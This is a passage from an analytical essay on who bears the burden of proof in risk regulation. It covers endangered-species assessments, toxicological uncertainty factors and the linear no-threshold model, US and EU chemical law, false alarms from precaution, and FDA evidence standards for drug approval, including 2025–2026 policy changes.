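*Turning Tides*, an article in *Ecology Law Quarterly*, objects that the decision prevents the Service from using predictive models to assess the danger to a species. This objection seems too strong, since Ginsburg told the Service to resolve or describe uncertainty with accepted scientific techniques. But it can be hard to tell a cautious model from a biased one, as a later dispute over oil and gas vessels in the Gulf of Mexico showed.

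When the Service estimated how many Rice's whales these vessels would kill, it assumed that people find only 5% of carcasses, so one known death from a ship strike implied 20. An expert for the oil industry objected that the seven carcasses found since 2002 would then imply 140 deaths from all causes, in a population of about 50. The government replied that the same assumption, applied to 67 years of records, implied a plausible 6.5 deaths a year.

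In *State of Louisiana v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2026), a judge in the US District Court for the Western District of Louisiana followed the lobster ruling and found that the Service had relied on a series of worst-case assumptions. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Drops Order to Redo Whale Study After ‘God Squad’ Action* (2026), he withdrew his order for a new assessment that April, after a federal committee exempted oil and gas activities in the Gulf from the Act.

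## Who bears the burden of proof for chemicals, and with what results?

In the lobster case, the court objected to a worst-case assumption in a scientific estimate. Toxicologists routinely make cautious assumptions because they can seldom measure how small doses of a chemical affect people. They test large doses on animals, or study people who had unusually high exposures, and use default rules to estimate the effects of smaller doses. The law separately determines who loses if the answer is still uncertain. A US agency may therefore have to prove that a chemical is dangerous but be free to use cautious assumptions in proving it.

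### Dividing by ten

Suppose rats that eat 10 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight each day show no harmful effects, while rats that eat more do. Toxicologists divide this dose by 10 in case people are more sensitive than rats, and by 10 again in case some people are more sensitive than the average person:

Acceptable daily dose = 10 mg/kg ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.1 mg/kg

For someone who weighs 70 kilograms, that is 7 milligrams a day. The divisors are called uncertainty factors, and toxicologists add more when data are missing. If even the lowest dose tested harmed the rats, toxicologists may divide by another 10, which would reduce the acceptable dose to 0.01 mg/kg. Since 1996, US law has also required an extra factor of 10 for pesticides in food, to protect infants and children, unless reliable data show that a different margin is safe. Gaps in the data therefore count against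 manufacturers, which gives them a reason to pay for better studies.

The conventional factor of 10 does not cover the worst case. Thalidomide, for example, harmed human fetuses at doses far below those that rats tolerated. But multiplying several factors produces more caution than any one of them. Suppose a factor of 10 is large enough for 95% of chemicals at each step. If the true ratios are independent and follow lognormal distributions, the combined factor of 100 is large enough for about 99% of chemicals, and a combined factor of 1,000 for about 99.8%. A regulator who aims for 95% at every step therefore ends up with a larger overall margin without deliberately choosing it.

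### Drawing a straight line to zero

Uncertainty factors assume that a chemical has a threshold, a dose below which it does no harm. For many carcinogens and for radiation, regulators instead use the linear no-threshold model, in which any dose adds some risk:

Extra risk of cancer = slope × dose

The Environmental Protection Agency's 2005 guidelines use a straight line when a chemical appears to act this way, or when scientists don't know enough about how it causes cancer. Suppose a daily dose of 10 mg/kg causes tumours in an extra 10% of rats. A straight line from that point to zero implies an extra risk of 1% at 1 mg/kg, and of one in a million, a common regulatory target, at 0.0001 mg/kg. That dose is a thousand times lower than the acceptable dose in the earlier example, so when nobody knows whether a chemical has a threshold, the choice of default can matter more than any of the measurements.

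Regulators can also keep a default for too long. In 1998 the EPA accepted that chloroform, a by-product of disinfecting water, probably causes cancer only above a threshold dose, but it still set its goal for drinking water at zero. A federal appeals court struck down the goal in *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2000) because the law required the agency to use the best available science.

For radiation, much of the evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombs. Their risk of cancer rises in proportion to dose down to about 100 millisieverts (the millisievert is a unit of dose that allows for the biological effects of different kinds of radiation), according to *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework*, a rule that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed in July 2026. Below that level, ordinary variation in cancer rates increasingly hides any effect,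 since about 20% of Americans can expect to die of solid cancers anyway.

A rough calculation shows how hard the effect is to find. Radiation protection bodies commonly assume that each sievert (1,000 millisieverts) adds about 5 percentage points to the risk of fatal cancer. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need this many people in each of two groups, one exposed and one not:

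People per group ≈ 2.5 ÷ (extra risk)²

At 100 millisieverts the extra risk is 0.5 percentage points, so a study needs about 100,000 people in each group. At 10 millisieverts the extra risk is 0.05 points, and each group needs about 10 million. Even a study that large could give a wrong result if the groups differed slightly in how much they smoked.

Critics of the model point out that cells repair damaged DNA and may adapt to low doses, so the true risk could be smaller than it predicts, or zero. Some argue for hormesis, the idea that small doses of radiation are beneficial. In 2015 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission received three petitions to abandon the model, double the dose limit for workers and raise the public limit to match. It rejected them in 2021 because it saw no compelling evidence for hormesis and no major scientific advisory body supported basing radiation regulation on it.

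Defenders reply that a threshold is unlikely, because it would require DNA repair to be completely effective at low doses. The Commission also cites a 2020 review, which found that any threshold would be no higher than 10 millisieverts, a fifth of the annual legal limit for American workers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* treats it as established that no dose is safe. The direct evidence at very low doses is not strong enough to establish this, but the critics have not demonstrated a threshold either.

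The straight-line model breaks this tie toward caution, though less so than models in which the risk per unit of dose is higher at low doses than at high ones. The choice of model matters most when many people each receive a tiny dose. If a million people receive one extra millisievert, the straight-line model predicts 50 deaths, while a model with a threshold above that dose predicts none. No study could detect 50 extra deaths among the 200,000 cancer deaths expected in the same group anyway.

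### Who has to prove what

The strictest rule in US chemical law is the Delaney clause, which Congress added to the food laws in 1958. It bars any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. The clause is a veto, because an additive that causes cancer in animals stays banned even if evidence shows that the risk to people is negligible. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court applied a similar clause to a dye even though the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had estimated the lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion. In January 2025 the FDA used the clause to revoke its approval of the food dye Red No. 3, which causes cancer in male rats, although it said the mechanism does not occur in people.

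Workplace regulators face nearly the opposite rule. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration cut the limit for benzene from 10 parts per million to 1, reasoning that no exposure to a carcinogen is known to be safe. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Justice John Paul Stevens, in the lead opinion, held that the agency first had to show that existing exposures more likely than not posed a significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour might well be.

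Stevens also allowed the agency to use cautious assumptions to estimate the risk, as long as reputable scientists supported them. The agency produced the missing estimate and adopted the same limit in 1987. Nicholson and Landrigan (1989), in *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation of occupational exposure to benzene*, estimated that exposures above the limit between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause 30 to 490 leukaemia deaths. In this case, putting the burden of proof on the regulator delayed a restriction that the evidence later justified.

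The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 also put the burden of proof on the regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency. It allowed about 62,000 existing chemicals to stay on the market without review. Before the agency could require a company to test a chemical, it usually had to show that the chemical might be dangerous, which was difficult without the tests. The Government Accountability Office found in 2005 that the agency had required tests for fewer than 200 of the existing chemicals. To restrict a chemical, the agency also had to choose the least burdensome measure that would give adequate protection. A federal appeals court overturned most of the agency's asbestos ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail.

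Congress amended the Act in 2016. The agency can now order tests without first showing a risk, and it must judge whether a chemical is dangerous without considering the cost of restricting it. A company can no longer start selling a new chemical just because the review period has expired. The amendment also removed the requirement to choose the least burdensome measure. In 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos companies still imported into the country.

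The European Union's REACH regulation, adopted in 2006, follows the principle of "no data, no market". Companies that make or import a chemical must collect data about it and file it in a central EU register, as Ranger explains in *EU REACH regulation* (2026). The duty begins at one tonne a year. Companies must supply the data, but if a registered chemical looks suspicious, the authorities normally have to show that the risk is unacceptable before they can restrict it. The burden of proof moves to the user only when the EU puts a substance of very high concern on a special list.

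| Rule | Who has to show what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| US food additives | The maker must show that the additive is safe, and cannot sell it if it causes cancer in people or animals | It stays off the market |
| US workplace limits since 1980 | The regulator must show a significant risk | The old limit stays |
| US new chemicals before 2016 | The regulator must show that the chemical may be dangerous | Sales can begin |
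| US new chemicals since 2016 | The regulator must find an unreasonable risk unlikely | The regulator must restrict or block it |
| US existing chemicals | The regulator must show an unreasonable risk | It stays on the market |
| REACH registration | The maker or importer must supply data | Sales can begin if the required data are there |
| REACH restriction | The authorities must show an unacceptable risk | It stays on the market |
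| REACH authorisation of listed substances | The user must show adequate control, or that the benefits outweigh the risks and no suitable alternative exists | The use must stop |

New chemicals often face a stricter rule than existing ones, so an untested replacement may have to wait while a more dangerous chemical stays on sale. In Tomasik's paper-bleaching example, presuming the worst about a new bleach would leave mills using chlorine.

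A rule about data also works only if officials enforce it. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026) describes 2,603 inspections in 29 European countries. When inspectors looked at imported mixtures, a third of the substances in them were missing a registration they needed. Inspectors also found breaches of the rules for 16% of the restricted substances they examined. The burden therefore falls more heavily on companies that comply than on those that ship unregistered substances from abroad.

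### How often are the alarms false?

Critics of precaution argue that it leads governments to regulate many risks that are trivial or do not exist. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a 2013 report from the European Environment Agency, examined 88 alleged examples. They found only four genuine false alarms:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided to have farmers plant extra corn, expecting a crop disease that did not return.
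- In 1976 the US government began vaccinating the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, because officials believed that it caused cancer in people.
- The FDA was slow to allow food irradiation, which kills germs and makes food last longer.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks. Critics had dismissed acid rain, for example, but a 1996 US government assessment found that it had damaged sensitive mountain forests. The evidence was unresolved for another third, including cancer from long-term mobile phone use. The rest were mainly alarms that led to no regulation, cases where critics had considered only one of several risks, and cases where removing one risk would have created another.

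The 88 cases are alleged errors, not a sample of regulatory decisions, so 4 out of 88 is not the error rate of precautionary regulation. Hansen and Tickner found the cases by searching for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and by interviewing experts, and most came from four publications. The true error rate could be lower, since most restrictions attract no such allegation. It could also be higher, because nobody writes about a useful product that a company abandoned before applying to sell it.

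The definition also makes false alarms hard to find. A case counts only if the government regulated and scientists later had at least "high confidence", meaning 67% to 95%, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. Unresolved cases do not count, so the burden of proof in effect falls on anyone who claims a regulation was mistaken. Strong evidence of safety is rare. When the review appeared, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

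If we exclude the unresolved cases, there were four false alarms and roughly 29 real risks, so about one in eight was a false alarm. Even this comparison omits an important complaint, that governments spend too much on risks that are real but small. Two of the four false alarms, the corn and the vaccine, were not restrictions on a product. The review concludes that fear of false positives is misplaced, but its evidence shows only that many famous accusations of overreaction were wrong or premature, not that mistaken restrictions are rare.

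Acting on a false alarm can still be a reasonable decision. The swine flu virus infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Every new flu strain that officials knew of had been followed by a major epidemic. The vaccination programme was budgeted at $135 million, and the 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion. On those figures alone, the programme was worthwhile if it had at least a 3.5% chance of preventing a similar pandemic.

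That calculation leaves out the harm from the vaccine, which reached 40 million people and, according to Hansen and Tickner, caused some deaths. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The head of the disease control agency and a few others reportedly rejected the idea during a break, fearing that distribution would then take too long, and the committee never properly debated it. The mistake may have been giving too little thought to waiting, rather than taking the threat seriously.

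### When the precaution does the damage

A government's response to a real danger can also cause more harm. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors and burned more imported fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found that people then used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, slightly more than the 1,232 deaths attributed to the evacuation around the plant.

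The deaths from the shutdown are a serious harm, and they should be compared with the harm that the other reactors might have caused had they stayed open, which depends on the probability of another accident. Comparing them with deaths from the original accident does not show that the shutdown was wrong, because closing the other reactors could not undo that accident.

Zero-tolerance rules can also protect a worse product. The National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) found that the Delaney clause could keep out a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while an older, more dangerous one stayed in use. In 1996, Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and instead required "reasonable certainty" that they would cause no harm.

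Regulators sometimes avoid such dilemmas by choosing an option between a ban and unrestricted use. In the 1970s, scientists found that nitrites, which protect cured meat from the bacteria that cause botulism, can form carcinogens in the body. No single substitute did everything that nitrites did. US officials therefore reduced the permitted amount in 1978 and required producers to add compounds that block the harmful reaction. According to Hansen and Tickner, residual nitrite in cured meat fell to a fifth of its earlier level, and protection against botulism was not weakened.

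### American policy in 2025 and 2026

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed two executive orders that challenge cautious assumptions in US regulation. One of them, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, tells federal employees to be open about how likely their assumptions are. It allows "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions and scenarios" only where the law requires them or they are "otherwise pertinent" to the agency's action. It cites the right whale assessment that the court rejected in the lobster case as an example of what went wrong.

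The order does not define "overly precautionary", and the exception for pertinent assumptions could be very broad. The extra factor of 10 for children's exposure to pesticides should remain because Congress required it. The ordinary factors of 10 are less secure. An official could defend them as reasonable estimates of how much sensitivity varies. An official could also defend them as a policy decision about how much protection people should have, since the order does not apply to the non-scientific parts of a decision. But multiplying several factors can produce a very unlikely combination, and opponents can object to it on that ground.

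The other order concerned nuclear power. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that the order criticised the linear no-threshold model as lacking a "sound scientific basis". It directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider both the model and ALARA, which requires operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even when they are already within the dose limits.

The Commission reconsidered the model and decided to keep a linear relationship between dose and risk, because it found no alternative with enough scientific support. It also declined to replace the model with a fixed safe dose for cancer, since no scientific consensus supports one. But its proposed rule would remove ALARA, the general duty to act on this cautious assumption about low doses. The dose limits would stay, and operators would have to take specified precautions that become stricter as doses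 approach the limits.

The Commission mainly complains that operators no longer ask whether a reduction in dose is reasonable. Many use almost any available method to reduce dose, and companies commonly spend more to avoid a given dose than the Commission's own guidance recommends. This complaint is about how people apply the rule, and a clearer spending limit might have addressed it. The Commission considered clarifying ALARA but concluded that this would not be a lasting solution. It expects the new rule to save industry and government a total of about $10.5 million a year. That seems modest beside its claim that excessive caution has stifled innovation, although the figure excludes benefits it could not quantify.

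McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, reports the Commission's position that its limits are well below the levels associated with health effects. That position is hard to reconcile with the risk model the Commission is keeping. If each sievert adds 5 percentage points to the risk of fatal cancer, one year at the worker limit of 50 millisieverts adds a risk of about one in 400. Few workers come near the limit now, partly because of ALARA. Whether doses would rise without ALARA depends on how many operators would keep their existing programmes, which the rule would allow.

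The Department of Energy went further, removing ALARA from its own radiation rules in January 2026 without adopting a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule was still a proposal on 27 August, when *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported on it. The Commission had said in July that it expected to finish the rule within months.

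### Europe abandons its REACH revision

The European Commission announced a major revision of REACH in 2020, intended to close gaps in the data, simplify restrictions and improve control of imports. The National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports that the Commission's internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected a first version in September 2025, and that on 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that no proposal would follow. She argued that companies needed legal certainty. Industry groups supported the decision and civil society groups opposed it, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended*.

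The basic rule of "no data, no market" therefore remains in force. The Council of the European Union expects the Commission to make narrower changes through comitology, in which committees of national officials vote on technical measures. These changes could include new data requirements and simpler paperwork. The EU also continues to restrict individual chemicals. The EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026) counts 11 restrictions adopted since 2022 and six more in the final stages.

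Other parts of EU chemical law are moving more slowly. The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026) reports that in November 2026 ministers approved a delay to revised rules on classifying and labelling chemicals. The rules will now apply from 2030 instead of 2028.

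## Who bears the burden of proof for new drugs, and with what results?

A new drug stays off the US market until the company that wants to sell it (the sponsor) has shown that it works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Under a 1938 statute, sponsors originally had to submit evidence of safety but not of effectiveness, and an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Sales could therefore begin if officials did nothing, as with new chemicals before 2016.

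Congress reversed this in 1962 after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, mostly in other countries. The drug never went on sale in the United States because FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking the manufacturer for better safety data. The Kefauver-Harris amendments required the FDA to approve each new drug before sale, and required sponsors to supply "substantial evidence" that it works. The effectiveness requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative.

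### From "substantial evidence" to a number

The statute defines substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect its maker claims. It does not set an error rate. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) explains that sponsors commonly use a one-sided significance level of 2.5%. At that level, patients taking the drug must do better than a control group by a margin that a useless drug would reach by chance no more than 2.5% of the time.

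The FDA traditionally expected two successful trials because the statute refers to "investigations" in the plural. If the trials are independent, a useless drug has a 1 in 1,600 chance (0.025 × 0.025) of passing both.

This is the chance that a given useless drug will pass, which differs from the share of approved drugs that are useless. That share also depends on how many of the drugs in trials work. The figures below assume that each trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effective drug:

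| | One trial | Two trials |
|---|---|---|
| Useless drugs that pass | 2.5% | 0.06% |
| Effective drugs that fail | 20% | 36% |
| Approved drugs that are useless, if half of those tested work | 3.0% | 0.1% |
| Approved drugs that are useless, if one in ten works | 22% | 0.9% |

*Is control of type I error rate needed* (2023) suggests that a success rate as low as one in ten may not be very rare in drug development. At that rate, a second trial greatly improves the quality of approved drugs, but regulators also reject more drugs that work unless sponsors run larger trials.

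The 1 in 1,600 figure covers only errors due to chance. The FDA warns that two trials with the same design can share a flaw, so two trials with different designs may be more convincing.

The standard is a margin rule because a drug can fail even when the evidence favours it. Suppose a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effective drug, and a useless drug would match or beat its result 2.9% of the time. That result is about four times as probable if the drug has the expected effect as if it has none, but it still misses the cut-off.

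### Safety has no such number

The 2.5% figure applies only to effectiveness. Every drug has adverse effects, so the FDA considers a drug safe if its benefits outweigh its risks when patients use it as the label directs. A riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women.

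Trials large enough to show that a drug works are often too small to reveal rare harms. If a drug kills one user in 10,000 and 3,000 people take it during trials, there is a 74% chance that it kills none of them. The FDA can ask for a larger trial before approval or more safety studies afterward, but it cannot expect sponsors to rule out every rare harm before approval. Uncertainty about a rare side effect therefore often doesn't keep a drug off the market, whereas inconclusive evidence of effectiveness does.

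### How strict should the standard be for a deadly disease?

Using the same cut-off for every disease ignores differences in how much each mistake harms patients. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the cut-off that would minimise expected harm for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the method in a working paper with the same title.

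The analysis begins with a loss function, which assigns a harm to each combination of drug and decision. *N* is the number of people with the disease, and *n* is the number in each of the trial's two groups.

| | Loss during the trial | Further loss if rejected | Further loss if approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug is useless and has side effects | *n* × *c*₁ | 0 | *N* × *c*₁ |
| Drug is effective | *n* × γ × *N* × *c*₂ | *N* × *c*₂ | 0 |

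Here *c*₁ is the harm that side effects do to each patient, and *c*₂ is the harm each patient suffers from going without an effective drug. The factor γ accounts for delay, since a larger trial makes every patient wait longer. With γ set at 0.00004, the delay from a trial with 1,000 people in each group does 4% as much harm as rejecting the drug outright.

The expected loss is then:

Expected loss = P(useless) × [*Nc*₁ × P(approve if useless) + *nc*₁] + P(effective) × [*Nc*₂ × P(reject if effective) + *n*γ*Nc*₂]

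The best design is the combination of trial size and cut-off that makes this sum smallest. To calculate it, Montazerhodjat and Lo make these assumptions:

- Half of the drugs that reach the trial work.
- An effective drug improves the average patient's result by one eighth of a standard deviation.
- Side effects have a cost of 0.07 per patient for every drug, on a scale where 0 is no loss of health and 1 is death. This comes from national estimates of the harm done by medical treatment.
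- The cost of going without an effective drug equals the severity of the disease. Severity is deaths plus years lived with disability, divided by deaths plus the number of people with the disease.

Severity comes to 0.71 for pancreatic cancer, so rejecting an effective drug is about ten times as bad for each patient as approving a useless one. For prostate cancer it is 0.05, which makes rejecting an effective drug slightly less bad than approving a useless one. The working paper gives these results, among others:

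| Disease | Severity | People per group | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Chance of rejecting an effective drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 1.3% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% | 1.5% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% | 1.7% |
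| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 1.8% |

The published article gives optimal thresholds of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The conventional 2.5% is therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer and too loose for prostate cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo also find that a conventional trial with an 85% chance of detecting an effective drug would be optimal for a disease with a severity of only 0.02 and about 15,000 patients.

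### What drives the result

The cut-off for pancreatic cancer is loose mainly because wrongly rejecting a drug is counted as ten times as harmful as wrongly approving one. The ratio of these harms also set the release threshold under the expected-value rule, but here it favours approval.

The cut-off for prostate cancer is strict because the disease is common enough, with about 3.7 million Americans affected, to justify a trial large enough to make both false approvals and false rejections rare. Such a trial would reject only 1.8% of effective drugs, whereas conventional trials often reject 10% to 20%. The result therefore supports larger trials for common diseases more than extra suspicion of their drugs.

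Several of the model's assumptions are questionable. For example, it counts the whole burden of a disease as the harm from rejecting an effective drug. A drug that improves results by an eighth of a standard deviation is unlikely to remove all of that burden for patients with pancreatic cancer. It might instead extend their lives by a few weeks.

The assumption that half of the drugs work is also generous for a disease for which most treatments have failed. Montazerhodjat and Lo defend it by citing equipoise, the principle that a trial is ethical only if experts are uncertain which treatment is better. But experts can be uncertain without thinking the chances are equal. A looser standard might encourage sponsors to test weaker drugs, which would lower the share that work.

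These assumptions matter a great deal. Keeping the pancreatic cancer trial at 1,027 people per group and applying the cut-off formula that Kaivanto uses gives these figures:

| Assumption | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|
| As in the working paper | 27.9% |
| An effective drug removes a tenth of the disease's burden | 8.1% |
| One drug in ten works | 8.6% |
| Both changes | 1.5% |

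With both changes, the conventional 2.5% is too loose even for pancreatic cancer.

Averaging over everyone with a diagnosis can also misstate how severe a particular patient's disease is. Prostate cancer gets a low severity because many people live with it for years, but a man whose cancer has spread and stopped responding to treatment is much worse off than the average patient. Similarly, a value of 0.07 for the harm from side effects may be too high for a mild tablet and too low for a toxic chemotherapy. Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge that more specific estimates would improve both figures.

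None of this justifies a uniform cut-off. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024), a review of similar methods, notes that rejecting an effective drug is likely to matter more for an invariably fatal disease than for high blood pressure, which doctors can already treat with many drugs. The method is more convincing as a reason to vary the standard than as a source of exact numbers.

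### What has delay cost?

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), by the economist Sam Peltzman, is the best-known attempt to measure the effects of the 1962 amendments. The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year in the decade before the amendments to about 16 a year in the rest of the 1960s. Peltzman attributed the fall to the new rules and found little sign that they had reduced spending on useless drugs. He estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

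Critics questioned both parts of this estimate. Peltzman used changes in demand to infer how many useless drugs people had bought. This method assumes that doctors and patients soon learn from experience which drugs work. A government review of drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 suggests otherwise. By 1984 the FDA had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, although doctors had prescribed many of them for years.

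The fall in new drugs also had other causes. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof of effectiveness. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the same underlying trend affected both countries, the American rules roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug, a much smaller effect than a simple comparison of the years before and after 1962 implies.

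In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge sponsors fees and hire more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs companies later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have later safety problems, so rushing seems to have done some harm. Neither study shows that the FDA should accept weaker evidence, because the reform mainly helped reviewers process the same kind of evidence faster.

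### What happens when approval comes early?

Accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992, does change the evidence sponsors need. A drug for a serious disease can go on sale because it improves a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that is reasonably likely to predict whether patients will live longer or feel better. The sponsor must still supply substantial evidence, but only of an effect on the surrogate. It then has to run further trials to confirm that the drug benefits patients.

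The leukaemia drug imatinib is an example of what patients can gain. The FDA approved it in 2001 because it restored normal blood counts. Prasad and Makary (2026) point out in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that its effect later became visible in national death rates.

Other drugs have done less well. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff (2024) followed 46 accelerated approvals granted to cancer treatments from 2013 to 2017. After at least five years, 63% had regular approval, sponsors had withdrawn 22%, and the rest were still unresolved. Only 43% had shown an improvement in survival or quality of life in a confirmatory trial.

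The remaining 57% includes cases where trials were unfinished or did not measure survival or quality of life well enough to detect a benefit, so it is not an error rate. Still, it shows that the FDA often gives regular approval without direct evidence that patients live longer or better. Judging whether the programme does more good than harm would also require an estimate of how much patients gained from getting the successful drugs early.

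Accelerated approval can also change who benefits from delay, because a sponsor that would otherwise lose sales while the evidence was in dispute can keep selling the drug. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature birth. In 2019 a confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women found that 11.0% of those taking it gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo. The sponsor contested the agency's proposal to withdraw the drug, which stayed on sale until 2023. Congress responded in 2022 by letting the FDA require sponsors to begin confirmatory trials before approval, and by speeding up withdrawals.

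### Why might regulators lean toward restriction?

Officials may prefer wrongly restricting a drug to wrongly approving one because the victims of a restriction are harder to see. Patients injured by an approved drug can sue, speak to journalists and testify before Congress. When patients die waiting for an effective drug, they die of their disease, and nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved. Alexander Schmidt, then FDA commissioner, complained in 1974 that he could not find a single congressional investigation into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count.

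However, the 2.5% cut-off is weak evidence of such a bias. According to Montazerhodjat and Lo, trial designers borrowed the conventional error rates from other industries, particularly manufacturing. A cut-off adopted this way can be too strict for some diseases even if no one chose it out of fear.

Regulators can also face pressure to make drugs available sooner. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. That month the agency issued rules calling for flexibility with drugs for life-threatening diseases. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, after intense lobbying by patients' families. The main trial had involved 12 boys, and the agency's own reviewers had opposed approval.

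People harmed by delay therefore have influence when they know they are affected and can organise. Sponsors also know how much a delay costs them. The people most likely to go unnoticed are those who would have benefited from a drug that no company developed.

### The FDA's changes in 2026

Since 1997 the law has allowed the FDA to accept one adequate and well-controlled trial together with "confirmatory evidence". The agency was using this option widely before 2026. BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 had only one pivotal trial (a main trial intended to support approval). *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017 new drugs most often had one supporting study.

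In February 2026, Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its centre for biological products, announced that the agency would by default require one trial plus confirmatory evidence. They argued that researchers now understand much more about how drugs work, and that a second trial helps little if both trials have a poor control group or measure the wrong outcome. A pivotal trial can cost $30 million to $150 million. The agency may still require a second trial if, for example, the drug's mechanism is unclear or the first trial has a serious limitation.

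A single trial can protect against chance as well as two can. If it had about 1.6 times as many participants as either of the original pair, and had to meet the 1 in 1,600 cut-off by itself, it would be as good as the pair at detecting an effective drug and rejecting a useless one, with about 18% fewer participants in total. However, it would not reveal a flaw in its own design.

If the trial keeps the 2.5% cut-off, the confirmatory evidence has to be stronger. An effective drug is 32 times as likely as a useless one to pass a conventional second trial (80% ÷ 2.5%), so the confirmatory evidence would have to favour the drug by the same factor to replace that trial fully.

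The FDA's draft guidance of June 2026 describes two ways to qualify with one trial. The sponsor can combine an ordinary trial with strong confirmatory evidence, usually from trials of related drugs or diseases. Alternatively, it can combine a "highly persuasive" trial with evidence from the early phases of development. The second route risks counting the early evidence twice, since that evidence was already a reason to expect the drug to work before the main trial began. Requiring a more persuasive trial helps, but the draft sets no specific cut-off for how persuasive it must be.

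The draft also allows the 2.5% level to vary. The FDA may expect a stricter level when there was little prior reason to think the drug would work, and may accept a looser one for a severe or rare disease without good treatments. Isakov and colleagues include these factors in their calculation, but the agency gives no formula for combining them.

A separate FDA draft from January 2026, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, covers trials that start with a prior probability and update it as results arrive. Such a trial might succeed if the final probability that the drug works is high enough. Sponsors can also use data from earlier trials, which is especially helpful when there are few patients. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), the FDA may agree to a design that exceeds the usual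 limit on false positives if the sponsor justifies the design in other ways. Much then depends on the prior, so the FDA wants to agree on it with the sponsor before the trial starts.

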